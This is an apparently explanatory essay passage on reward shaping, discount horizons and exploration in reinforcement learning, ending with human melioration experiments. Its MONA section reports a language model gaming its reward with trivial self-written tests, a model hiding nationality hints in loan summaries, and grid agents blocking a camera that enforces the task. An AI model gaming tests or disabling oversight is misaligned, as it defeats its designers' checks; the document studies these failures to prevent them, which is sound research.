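This is because the agent compares moves it has tried with moves it hasn't. If the estimates start at −1, even a slightly bad move turns out better than its estimate, so the agent repeats it and ignores the untried moves. If they start at 1, every move turns out worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times.

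Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints in the initial value estimates. The proof applies to learners with a fixed potential and a table of values, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it carries over to neural networks.

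Adding the same constant to every potential can strongly affect how well a neural network learns, even though, in a task that never ends, it changes every policy's return equally and so doesn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko found this effect in two standard tests, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Shifting the potentials in one direction made the pole-balancing agent fail almost completely. In the hill test, only two of the shifts they tried led to reliable success.

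Discounting causes another problem when potentials are large. Suppose Mario has covered 100 squares, γ is 0.99 and the potential is again the number of squares. A step to square 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so progress now brings a small penalty. Standing still earns −1, so moving on is still better, but an agent that has only tried moving on may switch to a worse action it hasn't tried. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially.

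*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the size of the rewards. This is an advantage because designers often have to find the right size by trial and error.

### The theorem also protects a bad goal

Adding a potential preserves the best policy under the ordinary reward, even if that policy is not what the designer wants. In the Mario level where the flag gives a reward of only 10, the total reward with a potential for progress is still 20 for collecting coins and 18 for the best finishing run. The agent may run towards the flag early in training, but if it learns well it will go back to collecting coins.

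Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the reward for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. That is right if the ordinary reward is for finishing the race. But the agent's only reward was the game's score. If that counts as the ordinary reward, adding a potential-based reward for progress round the course would leave circling as the best policy. To change that, the designer also has to remove the reward for hitting targets.

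A potential also can't correct a discount factor that is too low. With a flag worth 20 and γ = 0.95, never finishing has a higher discounted return than finishing, whatever potential is added. Tessler and Mannor's method could help because it is designed to change which policy is best for an agent with a low discount factor.

### Changing potentials and bonuses for novelty

A designer may want to improve the potential during training, as the agent's value estimates get better. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is safe if each extra reward is calculated from the potential of the situation the agent leaves, taken when it leaves, and the potential of the next situation, taken when it arrives. The terms then cancel as before.

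Many current algorithms store old moves and learn from them again later, which can break this pairing. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms no longer cancel if the program updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves. Recalculating both with the current potential restores the form of the original theorem, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

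A method from 2015 learned a changing potential from arbitrary advice, such as "move right or down". Its inventors claimed that it preserved the best policy as long as the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this was wrong. The term left over after cancelling is the current potential, not the potential at the start of training, and in this method it can differ between actions. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative uses the advice at full strength early in training and gradually reduces its influence to zero.

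Bonuses for novelty are harder to convert, because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 to give such bonuses as usual and subtract their accumulated total on the last step of the run. This preserves the best policy if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. The method worked in small grid worlds.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents never scored a point in *Montezuma's Revenge* when a final deduction cancelled their earlier bonuses. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction has to be much larger than an early bonus to cancel it. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of about 23,000 on step 1,000. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better, but still did worse than a plain bonus with no deduction.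 Reducing the bonus to zero by the middle of training gave good results at first, but performance fell sharply as the bonus ran out.

Their new method changes the bonus only when it would make a worse action look better or a best action look worse. It detects these cases by estimating the game's reward and the bonus separately. All the versions they tested scored higher on average than the plain bonus. The clearest improvement came from a version that introduced the corrections gradually, because the estimates are poor early in training. The proof assumes accurate values and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy, so in practice the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

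### Paying for gold and towers in Dota 2

One of the best-known successes of shaping rewards had no such guarantee. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, a program that played the team game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the program, so a reward for winning alone says little about which steps mattered. The researchers therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good. These are some of the amounts:

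| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |

A kill carries a negative reward because it also brings a lot of gold and experience, both of which earn reward. The deduction keeps the total from getting too high.

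Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potentials but acknowledge that the guarantees do not apply. The reward for health comes close to being potential-based, since a hero who is hurt and then healed gains nothing overall. But a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

Two other features probably helped keep the agents focused on winning. The program subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so gold that both teams collected at the same rate brought no advantage. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5. The researchers did this because heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late in the game would otherwise have dominated training, but it also increased the relative value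 of winning as the game went on.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, a figure that includes 3,140 games the human players abandoned. OpenAI had chosen the rewards at the start of the project, using its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. According to Berner and colleagues, the additional rewards were important for successful training.

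The rewards for gold and towers probably did little harm, because both help a team win. An opponent also punishes a team that collects gold while its base is under attack, whereas nobody interrupted the boat in the lagoon. But the reward itself did not rule out a similar failure. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which used a similar reward for a simple strategy game, warns that agents can earn more through other good behaviour than by winning. In that game, a win earned a reward of 10 and producing a combat unit earned 4, so three units were worth more than a win. The researchers avoided a much larger reward for winning because large numbers reportedly make learning less effective.

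A designer can also use such rewards to teach basic skills and then withdraw them. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) tested this in a game where owning more cities is the key to winning. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing never won, because they hardly learned any basic skills. Frequent rewards along the way brought the win rate to about 50%. Switching next to a rarer reward that reflected the number of cities raised it to 85%, and a final phase with only the reward for winning or losing took it above 90%. Going straight from the frequent rewards to the final phase gave only about 70%.

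## Does looking further ahead, or exploring more, solve the problem?

A designer can also change the agent instead of the reward. Raising the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for more, and better exploration makes the agent more likely to discover them. Both changes are suitable when the reward is misleading, but they can help the agent find the wrong plan sooner if the reward is misspecified.

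### Why researchers keep the horizon short

An agent with discount factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. In the invented Mario level with a flag worth 20, finishing becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.983. This gives a horizon of about 60 steps, the same length as the run to the flag. Even so, researchers often train agents with a lower γ than the task requires.

One reason is that returns are noisier over a long horizon, because the agent adds up more rewards and each may vary by chance. If the variations are independent and equally large, the variance of the return in an endless task is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the variance about five times as large, so the agent needs about five times as many runs to estimate a return equally well. Learning also takes longer, because the value of a distant reward has to spread back through many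 estimates.

When agents plan with a learned simulator, errors also accumulate. If each simulated step is right 98% of the time, all the steps in a 60-step simulation are right only about 30% of the time. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system of this kind that plans six steps ahead, observes what really happens and plans again. In tests of the trained system, planning further ahead took more computing time but did not consistently earn more reward.

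A shorter horizon can even lead to better decisions, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates the rules of its environment from limited data, then follows the best plan for those estimates. The designer scores the result with one discount factor, but the agent may plan with a lower one.

If γ is 0, the best policy is to take the highest immediate reward in every situation, whatever the rules are (assuming no ties). As γ rises, the best policy depends more on the rules, so more policies are candidates, meaning they would be best under some set of rules. With 10 situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates when γ is close to 1. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks best only because of errors in the data. This is overfitting, which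 also happens when a statistical model has too many adjustable parts for its data.

Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the agent can lose. When the agent knows the rewards and has to estimate only how situations follow one another, the limit is

loss ≤ R(H* − H) + 2RH² √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the largest possible reward, H* is the horizon the designer uses for scoring, and H is the horizon the agent plans with. S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of samples for each action in each situation. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

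The first term shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. The second grows with the square of the planning horizon but falls only with the square root of the amount of data. Lengthening the horizon from 20 steps to 100 multiplies its square by 25, so the agent needs at least 625 times as much data to keep the second term from growing. The limit on losses is usually smallest at some intermediate horizon, though actual losses may be far below it.

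The experiments followed the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 situations and two actions, and scored the agents with γ = 0.99. The agents learned the rules from 5 to 50 short runs of random moves. On average, the best γ for planning was between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In another test, a search program had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of runs. It did best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

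However, these random problems have rewards of all sizes throughout the environment and nothing like a flag, so an agent that looks only three steps ahead can still do quite well. The same agent would never leave the coins in the Mario level.

Jiang and colleagues also tested choosing γ by holding back part of the data and seeing which value worked best on it. This did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But if none of the recorded runs reached the flag, the held-back data cannot show that a longer horizon would help.

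### What exploration methods reward

A longer horizon doesn't help an agent that has never found the better option, like the A2C agents that settled on the nearby coins in the largest DeceptiCoins level. Exploration methods encourage the agent to go elsewhere, often with an extra reward. That reward is part of the learning method, and the designer can still judge the result by the original reward.

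*Novelty search* rewards behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. Search that rewarded robots for ending up near the goal solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search, which ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40. It did not penalise robots that had to move away from the goal before they could reach it.

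*Curiosity* rewards the agent for reaching situations it failed to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), one part of the program predicts the result of each action, and the size of its error is the reward. Familiar places stop producing reward as the predictions improve, so the agent moves on. Another part learns to identify which action led from one situation to the next. This makes the program focus on things the agent can affect and ignore things like random flicker in the background.

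The researchers tried this on *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. The agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster. Coins earned this agent no special reward, so a patch of coins could attract it only while they were new.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) extended the test to many more games, including a standard set of Atari games. Agents trained on curiosity alone often scored surprisingly well on the games' own rewards, probably because players who make progress tend to see new things. Randomness was still a problem for these agents. A screen that shows random pictures stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so it can keep rewarding a curious agent, just as a reappearing coin can keep rewarding an agent that collects coins.

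An agent may also discover a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it reached them. It picks a place, returns to it and only then starts exploring. If it finds a better route to a place, it replaces the old route. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored more than 43,000 points on average, almost four times the previous best result. Returning is easiest when the agent can save and restore the game, as Tom Murphy's program could.

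None of these methods identifies which of two discoveries the designer prefers. Once the Mario agent has found both the coins and the flag, its choice between them still depends on the reward and the discount factor.

### Students evolve Mario to collect coins

*Evolving Mario to Maximize Coin Score Using Neat and Novelty*, a student project by Han and Han at Swarthmore College, compared novelty search with score-driven search on a task where coins were the actual goal. Its simplified Mario levels had two hidden rooms worth 15 coins each. To enter one, Mario had to duck at the right spot, a move that did almost nothing anywhere else. In the simplest level, the two rooms accounted for 30 of the 42 coins.

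Both methods evolved small neural networks over 30 generations, with 100 networks in each. Score-driven search favoured the networks that collected the most coins, while novelty search favoured those that took unusual paths. During novelty search, the program also recorded which network in each generation had collected the most coins.

Score-driven search often found the left-hand room early but abandoned it once Mario had learned to collect coins along the upper platforms. The upper route scored higher at the time, but the best plan was to take the lower route and visit both rooms. In the large level with coin boxes, the search found a room and then abandoned it in three of ten runs.

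The table shows in how many of ten runs each method found both rooms, and the average share of the coins that the best network collected. In some conditions, the networks also received an input identifying the nearest source of coins, such as a loose coin, an enemy or a hidden room.

| Level | Extra input | Both rooms, score-driven | Both rooms, novelty | Coins, score-driven | Coins, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
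| Small | No | 8 | 8 | 83% | 83% |
| Small, with coin boxes | No | 0 | 0 | 19% | 24% |
| Small | Yes | 8 | 8 | 88% | 84% |
| Small, with coin boxes | Yes | 2 | 3 | 48% | 54% |
| Large | Yes | 3 | 4 | 61% | 66% |
| Large, with coin boxes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 48% | 48% |

In each condition, novelty search found both rooms in at most one more run than score-driven search did, a difference that means little with ten runs per condition. Novelty search usually found the first room sooner, but in the large level with coin boxes it took about 21 generations, compared with about 14 for score-driven search.

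The extra input made a much bigger difference. In the small level with coin boxes, it raised the number of runs that found at least one room from two to nine with both methods. Han and Han suggest that the input made the task less deceptive, because the networks could connect a type of object with the number of coins it gave.

### Do language models explore enough?

Language models might need less trial and error, since their training text includes a great deal about games and even about exploration. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on a simple task. Each model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a set of buttons with different average payouts.

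When the models reasoned in writing before each press, the smallest tried only 40% of the ten buttons on average, and the two larger models tried 65%. After about ten presses, they hardly tried anything new and mostly kept to the best button they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the buttons.

The largest model could work out what to do but often didn't do it. The researchers asked it to use a standard method called UCB, which adds a bonus to a button's average payout if the player has rarely pressed it. The model identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time and chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

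Training the models by reinforcement learning on the payouts helped somewhat. The smallest model tried a smaller share of the buttons early in training, but by the end its share had risen by about 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button raised the share from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every button at the start helped most. The 27-billion-parameter model then did almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently choose well once it had the information. This approach is practical with ten buttons, but a Mario level has too many routes to try them all first.

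Schmied and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, which are now old. The helper-choosing and gem-making experiments of 2026 found similar early commitment, and the gem-making experiment found it in the far stronger Claude Opus 5. There is less evidence on how often the strongest models commit early, especially when they can play the same game many times.

### When more foresight makes matters worse

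If the coins reappear forever, a far-sighted Mario agent needs a larger flag reward than a short-sighted one, by a wide margin, before it will finish the level. Looking further ahead can also worsen the problem with other misspecified rewards, because the agent can prepare exploits that yield reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore propose shortening the horizon on purpose. MONA, which they developed at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

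immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another program, but must judge the action by its expected usefulness and not by what actually happened afterwards. If an early action sets up an exploit, the later payoff does not reinforce that action. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the exploit, as long as the action that prepares it doesn't look especially useful.

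In the Mario level with a flag worth only 10, the agent with full foresight collects coins until time runs out. Suppose an overseer gives an approval of 10 for every step that leaves Mario enough time to reach the flag, and 0 otherwise. A MONA agent may collect some coins at first. When exactly 60 steps remain, a step towards another coin brings no approval and a step towards the flag brings 10, so the agent heads for the flag. It always finishes the level, although it may collect fewer than the eight coins it had time for.

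The approval resembles a potential because it depends on how promising a situation is. But a MONA agent looks only one step ahead, so the ratings don't cancel out over the run and can change which policy is best.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to write ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that passed them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests no longer influenced how the model wrote them. The model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set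 of good tests.

A small grid game called Camera Dropbox shows the effect of the horizon more directly. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second box adds 1 to the reward, and even a run of the maximum 50 steps loses only 0.5, so an agent with unlimited foresight would block the camera whenever it could.

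When the overseer's approval was accurate, agents with a short horizon did the task as intended, but agents increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew longer. When the approval was noisy, agents with a very short horizon often failed at the task, though an intermediate horizon could still give good results without the exploit. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes.

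Looking further ahead doesn't always bring more reward, or more exploitation. Farquhar and colleagues describe a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other. Only an agent that looks ahead to the end can be sure of choosing the path with the higher return.

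### What the overseer has to supply

MONA shifts much of the work from the agent to the overseer. If the overseer's approval equals the true value of each resulting situation under the best policy for the intended goal, the agent can find that policy by looking one step ahead. With a less expert overseer, the agent can still improve on what the overseer would have done, but it is unlikely to learn a long plan whose merit the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

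Letting the overseer check how things turn out can bring the exploit back. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but the researchers had arranged for nationality to perfectly predict which decisions earned reward. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA did not. When the researchers then based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hints returned, even though training was still short-sighted.

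MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could usually detect and fix those systems' exploits.

It is also unclear how well the method works when the overseer's judgment has to be learned from data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original researchers' data and found that agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and accurate approval never did, and they performed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the accurate approval with simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera either,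 but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This small pilot mostly used one run per setting and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to block the camera.

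## Do people also take the near reward at the cost of the whole?

Anderson and colleagues compared collecting coins with eating for fat and sugar, with good nutrition as the flag. The comparison is plausible because taste works rather like a shaping reward: people taste a meal immediately but can't feel its long-term effects while eating it. For most of human history, a sweet taste usually meant ripe fruit or honey, and a fatty one meant a rich source of energy. Food was often scarce, so eating plenty of both was seldom a mistake. Now that shops sell sugar and fat cheaply in any quantity, the same tastes are a much poorer guide to what the body needs. Similarly, rewarding the boat in CoastRunners for hitting targets went wrong because the course had a lagoon.

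### Does taste explain overeating?

In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues tested whether people eat more when their food is ultra-processed, which roughly means industrial products such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and ready meals. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days and ate each of two diets for two weeks, in random order. Ultra-processed food supplied 81.3% of the energy in one diet and none in the other, according to *Ultra-Processed Foods and Health Outcomes*.

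The researchers matched the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2025) adds that everyone received twice the energy they were likely to need, and that the researchers weighed the food before and after each meal. The trial therefore measured how much people ate when they could eat as much as they liked.

*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* reports that participants ate an average of 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost the extra weight on the unprocessed diet.

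This is good evidence that a change in the food supply can make people overeat, but it doesn't fit the comparison with coins very well, because participants rated the diets as equally pleasant and both offered the same amounts of fat and sugar. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points instead to energy density and eating rate. Someone who eats soft, energy-rich food quickly can take in a lot of it before feeling full. (The researchers had matched energy density too, but they included drinks in the calculation, so the solid food could still differ.) If this explanation is right, people overeat partly because the signal to stop arrives late.

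The participants also never chose between the diets, so the trial can't show that they preferred an early reward to a later one. Their choices within each diet may have been fairly sensible. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* argues that people respond to the calories in energy-rich meals, and *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* says they showed "nutritional intelligence" on the unprocessed diet.

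It is also unclear whether the result holds beyond two weeks. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* (2026) calls the trial pivotal but warns against using it to predict long-term weight. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026) describes a newer trial, UPDATE, in which 55 people with overweight or obesity followed two diets based on British healthy-eating guidelines for eight weeks. They lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food.

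### Why evolution might reward something other than fitness

If taste is a reward, evolution selected it, and the nearest thing to a designer's goal is fitness, meaning survival and reproduction. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto worked out in 2009 why the best reward for a learning animal might still differ from fitness. In their framework, each candidate reward R goes to an agent that spends its life learning from it. A separate fitness score F then rates the whole life, h. The best reward is the one with the highest expected fitness over the range of environments in which agents may find themselves:

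R* = the R that maximises E[F(h)]

In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness depended only on how much of the time it was not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward they found also favoured not being thirsty, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. With unlimited time, an agent would have learned without this extra reward that it had to drink before it could eat, but the reward spared an agent with one short life much of that learning.

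Marklund and colleagues warned about this arrangement, in which an agent is rewarded for a means as if it were the end. It works here because the simulated selection tested each reward in the kind of world where the agent would use it. If that world changes, the reward may no longer help, and evolution takes many generations to correct it.

Whether overeating is like a misspecified reward or a misleading one therefore depends on what counts as the return. A person with perfect foresight might still eat badly by a doctor's standards if the return is the total pleasure of eating, but might eat better if it includes how they will feel at 60. Anderson and colleagues assumed an answer when they wrote of a "global nutritional reward", because no human sense adds up nutrition over a lifetime.

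### Choices that make later choices worse

Laboratory games avoid this difficulty by rewarding people with points or money, which are easy to add up. Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues, including Drazen Prelec, used such games to study *melioration*, which means choosing the option with the better current rate of reward even though doing so lowers the later rewards from all the options. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) mentions novice typists who give up touch-typing because looking at the keys is faster at first. Each choice does a little damage and the person can stop at any time, unlike in the Mario level, where taking the ninth coin is fatal.

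Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, tested 78 students on a game of this kind. Each student chose between two buttons 250 times, trying to earn as many points as possible. If h is the number of times the student had chosen the long-term button in the last ten presses, the buttons paid

long-term button: 10 + 7h
short-term button: 30 + 7h

plus or minus a little random noise. The short-term button always paid 20 points more. But pressing it instead of the long-term button lowered h by 1 for the next ten presses, which cost 70 points in total. A student who always pressed the long-term button would end up earning about 80 points per press, and one who always pressed the short-term button about 30.

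Anyone who knew these rules would need very little foresight to play well, because the loss over the next three presses is already 21 points, more than the 20 gained. The long-term button is the better choice whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.75.

The students did not know the rules, and Otto and Love varied what the students saw after each press. One group saw only the points they had earned. Another also saw what they would have earned from the other button. The third saw a false figure for the other button, chosen so that the long-term button always looked 5 points better than the short-term one.

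| Information about the other button | Long-term presses | Share of the maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% |
| True | 21% | 51% |
| False | 90% | 93% |

Without extra information, the students chose the long-term button about half the time. Students given true information did worse, because after every long-term press they saw the 20 points they had missed. In that group, 19% tried the long-term button once and never pressed it again. Students given false figures had just as many numbers to read and did very well, so the extra numbers alone did not confuse people.

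Psychologists often attribute such failures to a conflict between an impulsive system and a reflective one. Otto and Love instead fitted the results with a single reinforcement learner that updated its estimates from both the points it earned and the points it missed. A2C learned to avoid the bankers in Invest for much the same reason.

### Is it irrational to choose the better-paying button?

Otto and Love's game did not show h, so the students were in much the same position as a Mario agent that cannot see the clock. Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, tested whether showing people the hidden state would help. Their participants chose between two robots that produced oxygen on Mars. One robot always produced more immediately but reduced the later output of both. A row of ten lights could show how often the participant had recently chosen the other robot. People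 with lights that matched the hidden state did better than people without them.

However, it matters how well the lights match the states. Zaval and Gureckis (2010), in *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*, gave 180 students 500 choices each in the same task, with zero, two, five or ten lights. Ten lights, one for each state, led to more long-term choices than two or five. The advantage over no lights was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The five-light group did worst and was the only one that did not choose the long-term robot more often than chance. In that group, the active light went round the circle twice as the state rose from lowest to highest, so the same light sometimes meant a low reward and sometimes a high one.

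Sims and colleagues concluded that people in these games may be choosing rationally, given what they can know. Their twelve students made 800 choices each, each paying either 2 cents or nothing. If a student had pressed the long-term button n times in the last ten choices, the chance of a payment was n/15 for the long-term button and 1/3 + n/15 for the short-term button. Always choosing the long-term button would have earned about $10.67, and always choosing the short-term button about $5.33. The students earned $7.72 on average. Seven clearly favoured the short-term button and three the long-term one.

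The evidence in this game is misleading for anyone who tries both buttons. A student who alternates is rewarded on a third of the long-term presses and two-thirds of the short-term presses. To discover how the game works, the student has to work out that past choices affect the rewards, how many past choices count, and that what matters is how often each button was chosen, not the order.

Sims and colleagues wrote a program that weighed all these possibilities by the rules of probability, without a person's memory limits. They gave it each student's record of choices and payments. With about half of the records, the program rated constant use of the long-term button as the *worst* strategy after 400 choices. When the program played the game itself, it also favoured the short-term button. If it chose at random, it would need more than 20,000 choices to find out which button was better in the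 long run, which would take a person almost 24 hours in the laboratory.

This undermines the inference from melioration to short-sightedness, since the program was designed to maximise its long-term earnings and still chose the short-term button. Better performance may still have been possible, because the program explored by a rule of thumb, the best way to explore being too hard to compute. Sims and colleagues found that repeating the previous choice 75% of the time would reveal the true pay-offs within roughly the 800 choices available. Nothing on the screen suggested this strategy, but a student who suspected that past choices mattered could have tested each button for a while.

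Missing knowledge may not fully explain why people take the short-term option. In earlier experiments that Sims and colleagues review, hints about the rules helped, but some people still chose it. The researchers add that their results don't show whether smoking is rational, because many smokers know the risks.

### Changing one's mind as the reward gets close

A person who knows that the later reward is larger may plan to wait for it and then take the earlier one after all. *Hyperbolic discounting* is a common explanation. It gives a reward of size A, available after a delay D, a present value of

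V = A/(1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose someone can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12, and k is 1 per day, a steep rate that makes the effect easy to see.

| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Day 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Day 9 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 5 |

Until day 7, the person intends to wait for the 15. After that, the 10 looks better, and on day 10 it looks twice as good as the 15. Someone who expects this change of mind has a reason to commit to the 15 in advance.

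Most learning programs use *exponential* discounting, which never produces such a reversal. Two extra days multiply the value by γ², however far away the rewards are. On every day, then, the 15 is worth more than the 10 if γ is above about 0.82 and less if γ is below that. An agent with γ = 0.8 takes the 10 and would have chosen it on day 0 as well. The Mario agent with a low γ is short-sighted in this consistent way, so it would have no reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

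A hyperbolic curve can also come from sensible caution. Suppose the rewards may disappear at a constant rate that the person waiting doesn't know. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the chance that a reward lasts until day D is exactly 1/(1 + kD). But a person who reaches day 10 and finds both rewards still available has learned that the risk is probably low. With k = 1, the 15 would then be worth 15 × 11/13, or about 12.7, and waiting would still be the better choice, so this kind of caution doesn't explain the change of mind.

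*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (2014), a review from the perspective of reinforcement learning, argues that hyperbolic discounting is probably not the only cause of such changes. People often abandon a plan because they see something tempting or their physical state changes. In one study it cites, women asked about a month before giving birth preferred to avoid spinal anaesthesia, but many changed their minds during labour. Pain can explain that change without hyperbolic discounting.

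The best way to resist a near reward depends partly on why people take it. If the sight of a cake breaks a diet, putting the cake away may help more than thinking about next year. Otto and Love cite experiments in which children waited longer for a bigger treat if they turned their attention away from the smaller one.

### Giving people points that match long-term value

A designer can also change the rewards that people see. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths used potential-based shaping to make the immediate reward agree with long-term value. They set the potential of each situation to its true value, so players needed to look only one step ahead to choose the best move.

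They recruited 250 adults online to fly an aeroplane between six cities. Each city offered two flights, which earned or lost points, and after each flight the game had a 1 in 6 chance of ending. Only one round trip made a profit:

| Flight | Real points | Points shown with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Smithsville to Jonesville | +140 | +2 |
| Jonesville to Williamsville | −30 | +2 |
| Williamsville to Bakersville | −70 | +2 |
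| Bakersville to Smithsville | −30 | +2 |

The real points add up to 10 per round. The difficult step is at Williamsville, where the better flight loses 70 points and the other loses only 30. A player who takes the flight losing 30 and continues round all six cities loses 10 per round. The player has to plan four flights ahead to see that the flight losing 70 is better. With shaping, the screen showed +2 for the better flight and −12 for the other.

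A second group saw points from a cruder potential based only on the distance to Smithsville. A third group got an extra 50 points for every flight that took them closer to Smithsville, with no penalty for moving away. The researchers scored everyone by the real points:

| Extra points | Median real score per game |
|---|---|
| None | −18.75 |
| Potential from true values | +5.00 |
| Potential from distance | −5.00 |
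| 50 for getting closer | −21.25 |

Players in the last group often flew from Jonesville to Clarksville, Smithsville and back to Jonesville. The real points for this loop add up to zero, but the players earned the bonus again and again. Practice also made them less likely to choose the correct flight from Jonesville. They behaved much like the agent on the simulated bicycle, even though they could see the whole map.

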